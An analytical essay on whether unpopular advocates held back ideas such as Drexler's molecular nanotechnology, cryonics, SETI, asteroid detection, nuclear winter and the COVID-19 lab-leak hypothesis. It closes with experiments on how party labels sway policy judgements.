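Drexler's allies had little reason to think the National Academies committee was hostile to them. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* welcomed the result and noted that Peter Diamandis, one of Foresight's own directors, sat on the committee. Speakers from Foresight and several allied groups had addressed its workshop. The committee still found the evidence too weak to support a prediction, and dislike of the movement is a poor explanation for that finding.

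Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, gave more specific reasons for doubt. In a 2005 post on his blog, Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he listed six problems and the research each one needed:

- **Surfaces.** Designers drew molecular gears with software that assumes atoms stay put if their bonds are satisfied. Atoms on a clean surface usually rearrange themselves, and some small diamond clusters grow a coat resembling graphite.
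- **Heat.** At room temperature, molecular parts constantly flex and jiggle. Drexler had calculated that the tip of a mechanical arm could stay within an atom's width of its target, but nobody had shown that a whole machine on equally wobbly mountings would work.
- **Friction.** Where Jones could compare Drexler's estimates with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Machines with so much internal surface might overheat.
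- **Power.** Drexler's electric motor existed only in outline, and its materials might not be stable.
- **Contamination.** Stray molecules would damage the works, so the machines need an extreme vacuum. They also have to take in raw materials, which calls for a valve that admits one kind of molecule and keeps out practically all water and oxygen.
- **A route.** Nobody had a convincing plan for getting from existing laboratory methods to the first machine.

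Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the leading researchers in Drexler's tradition, answered Jones after he had repeated several of these points in a magazine. Their reply, *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008), called the points "research challenges, not showstoppers". They wrote that most tiny diamonds keep their structure if other atoms cap the surface properly, and that experimenters had shown that two surfaces with mismatched atomic patterns can slide over each other with very little friction. These are good replies, but their answer on contamination was weaker. They would put the gears in sealed housings, which protects the gears but doesn't supply the valve.

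Jones wrote that fifteen years of intense research had produced little. Freitas and Merkle said that diamond machinery had received zero years of such research, because nobody had paid for any. If they were right, the lack of results was little evidence about whether the machines could work, and the question is why nobody had paid for the research.

### What the money explains

Eleven federal agencies reported spending about $1.1 billion on nanotechnology in the 2005 fiscal year, according to the National Research Council. Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, agrees with Drexler that the money encouraged existing fields to relabel their work as nanotechnology. He also thinks that fears raised by the more radical visions were "a strong stimulus" for mainstream scientists to declare those visions impossible. Jones was himself one of Drexler's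 main scientific critics, so he had nothing to gain by making the other critics look self-interested.

Companies had a similar stake because they worried about their investors, and Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance dismissed Drexler's ideas as "fantasies". But The New Atlantis doubted that Congress would have spent so much on stain-free trousers, and argued that politicians thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing. If so, chemists and companies both gained from Drexler's promises and stood to lose from his warnings. That would explain why officials kept making grand promises in speeches long after grey goo had become an embarrassment.

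Money is a good explanation for how fierce the attacks were between 2000 and 2003, and probably for Congress's change to its feasibility study. It explains the following years less well. By 2006 the programme was permanent, no moratorium had come, and a few million dollars for experiments would have threatened nobody's grant. Yet Adam Keiper wrote in a post for The New Atlantis in January 2010 that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, "not even toward the basic exploratory experiments" the Council had called for. Jones replied that the national programme had no doubt funded some of the work on triggering chemical reactions with microscopes. They disagreed partly over what counts as Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, but neither could point to a programme aimed at assemblers.

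Jones had already written that there was no conspiracy. A few million dollars was a small amount for American or even British science, he said, but very few scientists applied for such grants because very few thought the idea had "the remotest chance of working". He said he would reject a $50 million proposal for molecular nanotechnology if he had to referee it, but would suggest $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

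### Did the advocates bring it on themselves?

A chemist who expects colleagues to laugh won't apply for a grant, and neither will one who has read the proposal and doesn't believe it. An outside observer can't distinguish the two, so we can't use the missing applications to judge how much the movement's reputation mattered.

Luke Muehlhauser looked for the effect of reputation in Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He chose cases partly for their resemblance to research on the risks of advanced AI, which Open Philanthropy was then trying to build into a field. Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, had both grown unusually slowly. He noticed that advocates of both had courted the public before doing much technical work and had spoken dismissively of established scientists in neighboring fields.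 Those scientists resented seeing unproven ideas get more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that the attention had brought in large sums of money. They responded with boundary work, and the newcomers lost access to the people they most needed to recruit.

Muehlhauser held this view tentatively. He wrote that doubts about feasibility might fully explain the slow growth of both fields, and that he was "very uncertain" whether anything else had made much difference. He also did the study quickly, and it mistakenly credits George W. Bush with creating the initiative that Clinton had announced three years earlier.

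The nanotechnology case fits his account only in part. Drexler published a technical paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before his popular book, though his full technical treatment came six years after the book and experiments came much later still. The timing of the split fits even less well. If early publicity and rudeness had been enough to provoke exclusion, it should have come in the late 1980s or early 1990s. But eminent scientists associated with Foresight until the late 1990s, and the calls for a split came only in 2000, after Joy's essay and the launch of the federal programme. Scientists turned away only when publicity shifted from the benefits to the danger and there was a budget to protect.

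Drexler's close ties to cryonics and transhumanism did him some harm. Jones also points out that, despite Drexler's credentials, no relevant scientific community had trained him in its habits, and few people had checked his technical work in detail. Jones thinks this ambiguous position is why some popular histories of nanotechnology leave Drexler out, and he considers the omission a serious mistake.

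The press made the division sharper. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, studied the exchange between Drexler and Smalley in *Chemical & Engineering News*. They call such magazines "para-scientific" media, which are closely tied to formal scientific journals but also address other audiences. Drexler and Smalley each used the magazine to draw a boundary around nanotechnology in his own favour. Kaplan and Radin argue that the magazine also used the two men to make a more exciting read. Its point-counterpoint format turned scientists' many separate uncertainties about what nanotechnology could do into two irreconcilable camps.

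Jones accepted that living cells prove molecular machines are possible, but he thought they work because they are soft and make use of the constant jostling of molecules, so engineers should copy them instead of shrinking gears. His view fit neither camp, and that format left it out. Kaplan and Radin also believe that the controversy influenced policy and research agendas. It cannot have influenced the 2003 Act, because the magazine printed the exchange two days before Bush signed the Act. It more plausibly affected which projects young chemists thought respectable, but that effect is much harder to measure.

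### The British programme

After Prince Charles's intervention, the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a study. The two academies formed a working group that included social scientists, philosophers and members of campaign groups alongside senior scientists. Their 2004 report set grey goo aside and called for public debate early enough to affect decisions. Around the same time, Jones told physicists in *The future of nanotechnology* that visions of grey goo were "probably wide of the mark" but that radical nanotechnology might still bring great benefits.

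British scientists went on discussing those benefits with the people who had proposed them. In August 2005, Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, and others debated Drexler's ideas there. One speaker cited a virus and an enzyme as proof that sophisticated molecular machines exist, credited Drexler with the argument, and then asked whether it proved that Drexler's own designs would work. Jones even joined the working group for a technical roadmap that Foresight was preparing.

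In 2007 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder, brought researchers together for a week to devise projects on the "software control of matter", with Jones as director. Soft Machines' *New projects for the Software Control of Matter* describes the three they chose. One team would build a machine to link molecules in an order specified by a strand of DNA. Another would assemble tiny devices by positioning molecules and particles, and a third would develop the computing to direct such work. The council had set aside £1.5 million and eventually granted £2.5 million, although Nanowerk's *Building tomorrow's nanofactory* (2007) warned that a robot able to build materials molecule by molecule "may never" exist.

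The results were modest. UKRI's *Directed Reconfigurable Nanomachines*, the official record of the second project, gives the long-term goal as "an autonomous, abiotic nanomachine". The team did develop a way to find the same nanoparticle again on a surface two centimetres square after moving the sample to another laboratory, which is like finding a particular football in an area the size of Ireland. The project also inspired a successful public exhibition.

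Another British grant came closer to Drexler's programme. In 2008 the same council gave Moriarty £1.53 million to test whether a microscope could build diamond structures atom by atom. The Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally* reported that Moriarty had published a detailed critique of Freitas's plan for doing this, and that the project grew out of their correspondence. The grant notice listed Freitas and Merkle's institute as a partner, according to Foresight's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)*.

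Part of the reason the idea did better in Britain is probably that respectable physicists were proposing it, but they were also proposing something different. They asked for a few million pounds to do experiments that a microscopist could start within months, which was the kind of proposal the American committee had said it wanted. Moriarty's open partnership with Freitas and Merkle suggests that working with them did not rule out funding if the experiment was good. Jones thought the quarrel between Drexler's followers and mainstream scientists was largely American, and that researchers in Europe and Asia, who did most of the world's nanotechnology, took little notice of it. Yet no country there seems to have started a large programme to build assemblers either, which is some evidence that American stigma was not the main obstacle.

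The British projects took up Drexler's technical ambition but not his warning about runaway replication, which was absent from their aims. The call for new policy in response to the programme came instead from *British breakthrough highlights nanotech policy gap*, published by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a campaign group close to Drexler's ideas. A technical idea can spread beyond its movement because other scientists have their own uses for it, but few of them have a use for the movement's warnings, particularly warnings about their own work.

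Some molecular machines did not come from Drexler's ideas. Chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for making synthetic ones, and the University of Manchester's *Scientists create world's first molecular robot capable of building molecules* describes a 150-atom robot that moves a single molecule with an arm. Jones traces this kind of work to supramolecular chemistry, which has its own history and leading figures, so its success should not be counted as a late success for Drexler's movement.

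### What has been built since

For years nobody knew whether Drexler's chemistry worked with carbon. In May 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, a private company in Ottawa, showed in a paper that some of it does. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors.

*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at four degrees above absolute zero. The team stood tool molecules, each holding a pair of carbon atoms, upright on one surface and brought a flat silicon chip down towards them. Hydrogen covered the chip except at two spots, where the team had removed a hydrogen atom to expose reactive silicon. They switched off the voltage and moved the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the chip away, the carbon's bond to the tool broke,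 leaving the pair in place on the chip.

Smalley had doubted that a mechanical tool could do either of these things reliably. Here the reaction went as intended in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team used 18 carbon atoms to write an X on the silicon, and stacked one pair on another to make chains of four. A second paper from the company, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), reports adding carbon atoms to a bare silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it.

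These experiments are still a long way from a factory, and nothing in them copies itself. The most elaborate sequence for which Cowie and colleagues give success rates has four transfers, and it works about 70% of the time if the steps are independent. At a 93% success rate per step, a hundred transfers would finish without an error less than once in a thousand attempts, so the committee's worry about accumulating errors still applies.

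The weakness of the evidence explains most of what happened to molecular manufacturing. A sympathetic committee could not vouch for the idea, and the first controlled carbon structures took until 2026 even with skilled people and private money. The budget explains why scientists in 2001 called the idea impossible when the evidence supported only "unproven". Association probably explains the least. It gave scientists a convenient way to dismiss Drexler and may have put off some who would otherwise have tried an experiment. If a well-liked chemist had proposed assemblers in 1986, American laboratories might have tested the chemistry a decade or two sooner, but it's hard to believe anyone would have a working assembler today.

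Scientists and officials were right to put nanoparticles first, since people were already rubbing them into their skin, and neglecting grey goo has not yet harmed anyone. But they were wrong to stop asking how far away it was. The preliminary studies Jones had in mind would have cost about a five-hundredth of one year's federal nanotechnology budget, and governments could have repeated them every few years to learn whether to start worrying. People who worry about AI took up the question instead. Some of them fear that a hostile system could invent such machines as a weapon. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 post by a computational physicist on the rationalist forum LessWrong, reviewed how far the research had got and whether an AI could finish it quickly. Twenty years earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to give much the same job to the National Research Council.

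## Which other ideas were held back by their advocates, and which recovered?

Nanotechnology is a hard case to learn from because Drexler's idea had thin evidence as well as embarrassing supporters. Other ideas with embarrassing supporters fared differently. Biologists who freeze living tissue excluded advocates of cryonics, the freezing of dead people. Congress cancelled NASA's search for alien civilisations amid jokes about Martians, but within a few years it was pressing NASA to look for dangerous asteroids, which had also been ridiculed. Nuclear winter and the laboratory origin of COVID-19 each became associated with one side of a political fight, and scientists still argue about both. Cryonics and the search for aliens are not risk agendas, but their gatekeepers also had to decide whom to associate with.

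### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

In a 1964 book, the physics teacher Robert Ettinger popularised cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival. Cryobiologists study how cold affects living cells, and their work lets clinics store blood, sperm and embryos.

Cryonicists and cryobiologists began on fairly good terms, according to *Cold War* (Darwin 1991), a history by a leading cryonicist who warns readers that he was one of the war's "generals". When a member of the Cryonics Society of New York died unexpectedly in July 1968, the society telephoned the cryobiologist Arthur Rowe, later one of the movement's sternest critics, who gave practical advice on chemicals and temperatures. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, took the society's money for research on freezing rat hearts and wrote a column for its newsletter. By about 1970, colleagues had pressed Karow and the other cryobiologists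 on the movement's scientific advisory board to resign, and Karow told Darwin he had "learned his lesson".

Cryonicists' own conduct then gave people a stronger reason to avoid them. Shoffstall (2016), in *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality*, a dissertation based on the movement's private archives, describes the collapse of the New York society in 1974 and the discovery in 1979 of nine abandoned, thawed bodies in a vault at Chatsworth, California. The Chatsworth discovery gave people good reason to doubt that a cryonics company would keep its promises, though it was no evidence about whether freezing preserves a brain. Lawyers still worry about this, and *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* argues that, without proper regulation, these companies can exploit dying people.

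In 1981 the Society for Cryobiology began drafting a policy on what it called "cadaver freezing". *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (ciphergoth, 2010) reproduces the drafts. They come from the website of Alcor, a cryonics company, but the wording is the Society's own. One draft put the prospects of reviving a frozen person at zero, another said the board declined to discuss how remote the possibility was, and a third, from March 1982, called the prospects "infinitesimally low". The drafters had not settled on a scientific judgement, but they agreed throughout that the Society should condemn the practice. Early versions also said that selling it bordered on fraud. Darwin threatened to sue over that word, and the final statement called freezing the dead "an act of faith, not science".

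A bylaw that took effect in September 1982 let the board refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing dead people in order to revive them. Only 46% of about 395 members voted on the new bylaws, and 92% of those voted in favor, so roughly 170 people approved them.

A cryobiologist who sympathised with the cryonicists told Darwin that a slide show had provoked the ban. At the Society's 1981 meeting, a session chairman invited Darwin to explain cryonics to about 15 people, and rumours soon spread that the slides had shown severed heads. According to the cryobiologist, the Society's officers asked what would have happened if a reporter had been there. Darwin himself lists more causes, including envy of the attention cryonicists received.

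The board's 1985 decision is harder to explain by the evidence on cryonics. Cryonicists had presented research on cooling dogs and replacing their blood, which did not involve freezing anybody. The board told the Society's journal not to publish the abstracts because this "would be detrimental to the Society for Cryobiology", according to minutes that Darwin quotes. Ten members voted in favour and one abstained. The researchers had already agreed to remove their institution's name. A vice-president of the Society later said on television that reviewers had found the work unscientific, but the recorded reason concerned the Society's reputation.

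Peter Mazur, a director of the Society, wrote candidly about that reputation in a letter to its lawyers the next year. He thought cryonics had no scientific validity and disliked that cryonicists charged for it, but he also feared that their presence would damage cryobiologists' careers and drive away members. He wrote that scientists who believed in cryonics privately and otherwise did normal work did "not cause us much concern". Since private believers would be just as wrong as public ones, this distinction makes sense only if Mazur was worried about cryobiologists being publicly associated with cryonics.

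This is good evidence of stigma by association, but weaker evidence that stigma held cryonics back. Muehlhauser, in the study for Open Philanthropy, thought the hostility might have slowed the growth of cryonics, but was as unsure of this as he was in the case of nanotechnology. *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics*, a 2022 review, attributes the shortage of research to the Society's hostility, but takes its account of that hostility from Alcor. The Society dropped the bylaw in December 2017, but its 2018 statement softened its position only slightly, replacing "faith" with "hope". The statement still says that nobody knows how to revive a whole mammal, and calls freezing the dead "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

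Organ preservation, the more respectable half of the subject, has done much better. Transplant surgeons want stored kidneys regardless of their views on immortality. In 1981 the Society's drafters could write that nobody had successfully frozen an intact animal organ. In October 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota revived pig kidneys after up to a year at −150 °C, with little damage to their vital functions, as Phelan (2026) reported in *Scientists Just Revived Pig Kidneys Frozen for a Year*.

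Doctors may also have become less dismissive of cryonics itself. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American physicians. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that preservation under ideal conditions keeps enough information in the brain to make future revival possible. That is much higher than "infinitesimally low", though it covers only whether the information survives, not whether anyone will ever use it. Few physicians are experts on freezing, and 47% of those surveyed still found the whole idea implausible.

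### Aliens and asteroids

NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) used radio telescopes to listen for signals from other civilisations. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave the plan a Golden Fleece award, a mock prize for wasteful spending, and accused NASA of exploiting the popularity of *Star Wars*, according to CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little*. The astronomer Carl Sagan later persuaded Proxmire to change his mind, and NASA started its main search in October 1992.

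It lasted less than a year. Congressional staff blamed a "giggle factor", according to Veggeberg's *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*. A representative could easily get into the newspapers by linking the programme to flying saucers, as John Duncan of Tennessee had just done in the House. SETI astronomers had tried hard to keep their distance from people who believe in flying saucers. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, a philosophy paper on how scientists treat unpopular ideas, calls the astronomers' intolerance of these believers "particularly flagrant". This distancing persuaded other astronomers but had little effect on politicians, who had no reason to stop joking about the programme.

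In 1993 Senator Richard Bryan told NASA's administrator that the agency's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) "doesn't pass the smell test", according to KQED. He also called it a "great Martian chase", The Independent reported. That September the Senate voted 77 to 23 to end the search. AIP's *Senate Action on SSC, NSF, NASA* (1993) put the saving at $12.3 million in an $87 billion bill, or about one dollar in every 7,000. The same week senators voted 59 to 40 to keep the space station, for which their bill provided nearly $2 billion. A tight budget explains why they wanted to cut something, but not why they chose SETI, which was easy to ridicule and, unlike the station, supported hardly any jobs in their states.

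Private donors kept part of the search going through the SETI Institute in California. By July 2001 the institute's work was respectable enough for a House subcommittee to include it in a hearing on life in the universe (Cowing, 2001, *Is there Intelligent Life in Washington?*). But NASA's astrobiology programme still left SETI out. Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again* suggested the giggle factor as one likely reason, though it said NASA's reasons were not completely clear.

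Asteroid detection began with the same handicap. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's work on near-Earth objects, recalled in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) that people used to laugh and ask when the last impact had been. Clark Chapman, one of the astronomers who first publicised the danger, writes in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) that he and David Morrison asked in 1988 to speak about the modern risk at a conference on mass extinctions. The organisers at first refused, partly because they feared the subject would distort a rational discussion of the dinosaurs, but eventually allowed a poster.

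Congress was more receptive. In 1990 George Brown's House science committee told NASA to study how to find asteroids and stop them. Morrison's group proposed six telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, slightly less than SETI's running cost. Over 25 years they would find 90% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit.

The second study hurt the cause. It brought astronomers to Los Alamos in early 1992 to meet weapons scientists, including Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and championed President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield. Teller's colleague Lowell Wood argued that small, frequent asteroids were a great danger, and many of the other weapons scientists had prepared plans to shoot them down with missile-defence technology. The astronomers replied that such objects burn up in the atmosphere.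 The organisers kept reporters out, so reporters interpreted the meeting for themselves. The *Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"

Chapman thinks the giggles and the quarrel over Teller were part of why NASA wanted so little to do with the subject. Wesley Huntress, the NASA official in charge of exploring the solar system, also saw an asteroid survey as competition for the basic science he preferred. Of a reported $1.5 million set aside to improve the searches, less than $500,000 remained by the time NASA awarded the grants.

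Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 in 1993, already broken into pieces. In July 1994, astronomers around the world watched the pieces hit Jupiter and leave dark scars as wide as the Earth. Brown's committee then challenged NASA to act, and in 1998 the agency accepted a goal of finding 90% of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years. In testimony published by SpaceRef (2002), Morrison told the committee that the survey was more than half complete, and that ten years earlier the subject had had very little support outside the committee. Congress gave NASA a harder target in 2005, and in 2022 the agency deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

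The comet had taught astronomers little about how often such objects hit the Earth, because by Chapman's account their statistics were already robust in 1990. The advocates had not changed either, and still included Teller. Uptake rose mainly because people had seen an impact and stopped laughing, which suggests that ridicule had been holding the agenda back. It also helped that NASA could pay for the telescopes without accepting Teller's bombs. And the survey was sure to produce results, because every large asteroid that astronomers find and rule out reduces the remaining risk. SETI had no such guarantee, since years of silence show only that nobody has signalled in the directions and at the frequencies searched.

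### Nuclear winter

Sagan and Teller had already fought over the climate effects of nuclear war. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war would fill the air with enough smoke to block sunlight. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then calculated the effect on temperature. Their paper, published in *Science* in December 1983, found that a war of several thousand megatons could darken the sky within weeks and lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. They had to use a very simple model, a single column of air with no winds, and acknowledged that heat from the oceans would moderate the cold.

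Sagan told the public about nuclear winter nearly eight weeks before *Science* published the paper, in an article for *Parade*, a magazine that came free with Sunday newspapers. A large press conference in Washington followed the next day. About a hundred scientists had examined the work at a private meeting that spring, but most researchers heard of it from the news. Sagan also wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that governments should cut their arsenals below the level that might trigger a nuclear winter. The finding suited campaigners for a nuclear freeze, who were then at the height of their influence, and it was an obvious target for supporters of Reagan's build-up. Teller published a sceptical reply in *Nature*, and conservative magazines accused the scientists of presenting politics as physics.

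Institutions nevertheless took up the question quickly. The National Research Council found "a clear possibility" of severe effects, but also enormous uncertainty. In 1985 the Defense Department told Congress that it too accepted the possibility, but it drew the opposite conclusion to Sagan's and argued for strong deterrence and missile defence. It also helped fund further research. An official body can evidently accept a finding from its opponents if it can use that finding to support its own policy.

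The strongest scientific challenge to nuclear winter came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, who didn't object to Sagan's politics. In 1984 they had helped produce a three-dimensional simulation that supported the basic effect. By 1986 they had a better one that showed much milder cooling, soon called "nuclear autumn", and they wrote that the most apocalyptic conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability". Nuclear winter lost support after 1986 largely because of this work. Sagan lost further credibility after he warned in 1991 that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt the weather across South Asia. The smoke stayed low and the disaster didn't happen. A failed prediction is a fair reason to trust somebody less, so stigma doesn't explain all of Sagan's lost credibility.

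The idea of nuclear winter revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and others used modern climate models to simulate a war between India and Pakistan. They found that sunlight would heat smoke and lift it high into the stratosphere, where it could stay for years. A hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs might cool the world by more than 1 °C. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Open Philanthropy paid for some of this work.

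The dispute is now mostly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the fires and found that very little would. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled a place with too little to burn. Crop losses depend heavily on the amount of soot. In 2025 Yuning Shi and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University estimated that world maize production would fall by about 7% after the smallest war they considered and by about 80% after the largest. The National Academies reviewed the subject that year at Congress's request and found large uncertainties at almost every step, starting with how much would burn. A United Nations scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to report in 2027. Three nuclear-armed states, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, voted against creating it.

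Politics made the argument nastier and probably discouraged some people from joining it. But the estimates fell in the 1980s and rose again in the 2000s because the models changed. For about fifteen years after the Cold War very few people did any modelling, and the simplest explanation is that governments and foundations had stopped worrying about nuclear war.

### The laboratory-origin hypothesis

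The first outbreak of COVID-19 was in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading laboratory for bat coronaviruses. The virus might have passed naturally from an animal to a person, or a researcher might have caught it at work. Some people claimed that China had built it as a weapon. In early 2020, scientists and journalists often treated the laboratory accident and bioweapon theories as one, even though an accident requires no malice and many laboratory accidents have happened before.

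In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a letter in *The Lancet* that condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The letter did not disclose that its organiser, Peter Daszak, ran a charity, EcoHealth Alliance, that had passed American grants to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In March, five virologists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Private messages later obtained by Congress show that some of them had taken the possibility much more seriously a few weeks earlier.

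President Trump said on 30 April 2020 that he had seen evidence that the COVID-19 virus came from a laboratory, but he did not describe it. He was also blaming China for the pandemic and calling the disease "the Chinese virus". US intelligence agencies said on 30 April that they were still examining both an animal source and a laboratory accident. Keeping both possibilities open was reasonable, but for the next year few scientists were willing to defend that position in public.

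In May 2021, eighteen scientists wrote in *Science* that a laboratory accident and natural spillover both remained viable explanations for the origin of COVID-19 and needed a proper investigation. One of them, the molecular biologist Alina Chan, told NBC News that in 2020 "it was scarier to be associated with Trump". Less than two weeks after the letter appeared, President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to report on the virus's origin within 90 days.

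Of all these cases, this one comes closest to the first section's test for stigma, in which respected outsiders make the same claim on the same evidence. Very little evidence for an accident had appeared between the two letters, but Trump had left office and well-known virologists were now asking the question. The match is imperfect because two other developments had given cautious scientists new reasons to speak. Investigators had spent a year looking for an infected animal without finding one, and a joint mission by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China had called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" after seeing so little of the relevant data that the head of the WHO said further study was necessary. Still, Chan had argued for an investigation throughout and gave a specific explanation, and it's hard to see why else so many people changed their tone in a few weeks.

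The lab-leak hypothesis remained unproven after the stigma lifted. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who signed the *Science* letter, later led a 2022 study that found the earliest known cases clustered around a market selling live animals. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77%.

Some American intelligence agencies have moved towards the view that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In 2021 four agencies leaned towards a natural origin with low confidence, and only the FBI favoured a laboratory. The Department of Energy joined the FBI in 2023 and the CIA did so in January 2025, both with low confidence, and the CIA said it had no new intelligence. In April 2025 the White House published a web page presenting the laboratory leak as fact. Two months later the WHO's advisory group concluded that the available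 evidence favoured an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the necessary data.

The US government acted on the lab-leak hypothesis before it had been confirmed or ruled out. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding of dangerous research on viruses in China and some other countries, and a pause on such research at home until officials had written stricter rules. Many biologists had wanted tighter laboratory safety since well before the pandemic, for reasons that don't depend on what happened in Wuhan. The hypothesis's association with Trump had once kept scientists away from the question, but by 2025 it was the reason the government acted.

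### What separates the cases

| Idea | Who carried it | What gatekeepers did | What changed the outcome | Can association be separated from evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryonics | Small societies selling a service | Cryobiologists barred and shunned them | Very little; organ freezing advanced separately | Yes for the dog research, hardly at all for cryonics itself |
| SETI | NASA astronomers | Congress cancelled it | Private donors rescued part of it | Largely, since the saving was trivial |
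| Asteroid detection | A few astronomers, then weapons scientists | NASA kept its distance | A comet hit Jupiter, and a House committee insisted | Fairly well, since the estimated risk barely changed |
| Nuclear winter | Sagan and opponents of the arms race | Official bodies studied it, while critics attacked its politics | Better models, in both directions | Partly |
| Laboratory origin | Trump and his allies, then some scientists | Leading virologists dismissed it | Respected scientists asked again after Trump had left office | Better than in the other cases, though evidence shifted a little |

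A visible event helped the asteroid survey more than anything else did. The only such event that could have helped SETI was an actual signal. The nearest equivalent for nuclear winter was the smoke over Kuwait, which weakened its case, and Chatsworth similarly hurt cryonics.

Adoption by a respected institution seems to matter more often. Brown's committee kept attention on the asteroid question for years before the comet arrived, and the National Research Council gave nuclear winter credibility that didn't depend on Sagan. No comparable institution adopted cryonics. But institutions also choose questions that already look promising, so their support is partly a result of good evidence, not only a cause of recovery.

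A cheap test also helps because a gatekeeper can agree to it without conceding anything. Gradowski gives the example, from outside these cases, of the idea that birds sense the Earth's magnetic field, which a famous biologist dismissed as "absurd" in 1879. In 1966 Wolfgang Wiltschko, then a doctoral student, and Friedrich Merkel used electric coils to turn the magnetic field around some caged robins, and the robins turned with it. Nobody can run such a simple test for nuclear winter or cryonics, and the best evidence about Wuhan may no longer exist.

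In several cases, the only part of the idea that recovered was the part others could use without joining the movement. Surgeons could freeze kidneys, NASA could count asteroids, and the Pentagon could study the smoke from nuclear war while buying more warheads. The same happened with nanotechnology.

These comparisons cannot show how often association holds an idea back. With five cases and at least four possible factors, almost any theory will fit, and it is easy to find a turning point when you already know the outcome. The cases are also famous, and ideas usually become famous by recovering or by failing spectacularly. Most ideas with unpopular advocates probably fade away, some deservedly, and leave no history to compare.

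Gradowski's own argument has a stronger form of this weakness. Gradowski contends that hostility to fringe theories harms science, citing continental drift, germ theory and other ideas that scientists once ridiculed and now accept. Those examples show that ridicule can delay a true idea, by about half a century in the case of drift, but not how many false ideas it saved scientists from pursuing. Gradowski quotes Sagan's reply to people who compared themselves with Columbus, "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". To learn how often such ridicule was mistaken, a historian would have to start with a list of ideas drawn up before anyone knew which were true, such as every proposal that one funding agency turned down in a given year, and then follow all of them.

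## What do experiments show about unpopular messengers?

Experimenters can change the messenger while keeping the evidence the same, which seldom happens in history. They give everyone the same proposal, randomly assign whose name is on it, and compare the average answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so a difference too big to be luck must come from the name. Psychologists and political scientists have run such experiments on welfare, meat, climate change and vaccines. Their results show how people treat messengers in general, though the reaction to effective altruists could be stronger or weaker.

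### Party labels and policy content

Geoffrey Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, recruited 79 university students with strong views on welfare, 48 liberal and 31 conservative. Each read a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare scheme. In one version, a family with one child got almost $800 a month, medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition, which was more than any real American programme offered. In the other, it got $250 a month for at most 18 months. Cohen also varied which party supported the scheme. Half the students read that 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives backed it but only 10% of Republicans did, and the other half read the reverse.

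On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberals gave the scheme an average of 5.5 when Democrats backed it and 3.2 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.5 when Republicans backed it and 2.7 when Democrats did. Whether the scheme was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's ratings. Liberals preferred a harsh scheme from Democrats (5.7) to a generous one from Republicans (3.8).

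The students did care about content when they didn't know where the parties stood. In a second experiment, 54 liberals gave the generous scheme 4.8 and the harsh one 3.3 when neither was linked to a party. When Cohen added that Democrats supported the harsh scheme and Republicans the generous one, the harsh scheme scored 5.0 and the generous one 3.2. Students who considered themselves well informed about welfare followed their party as closely as the others did.

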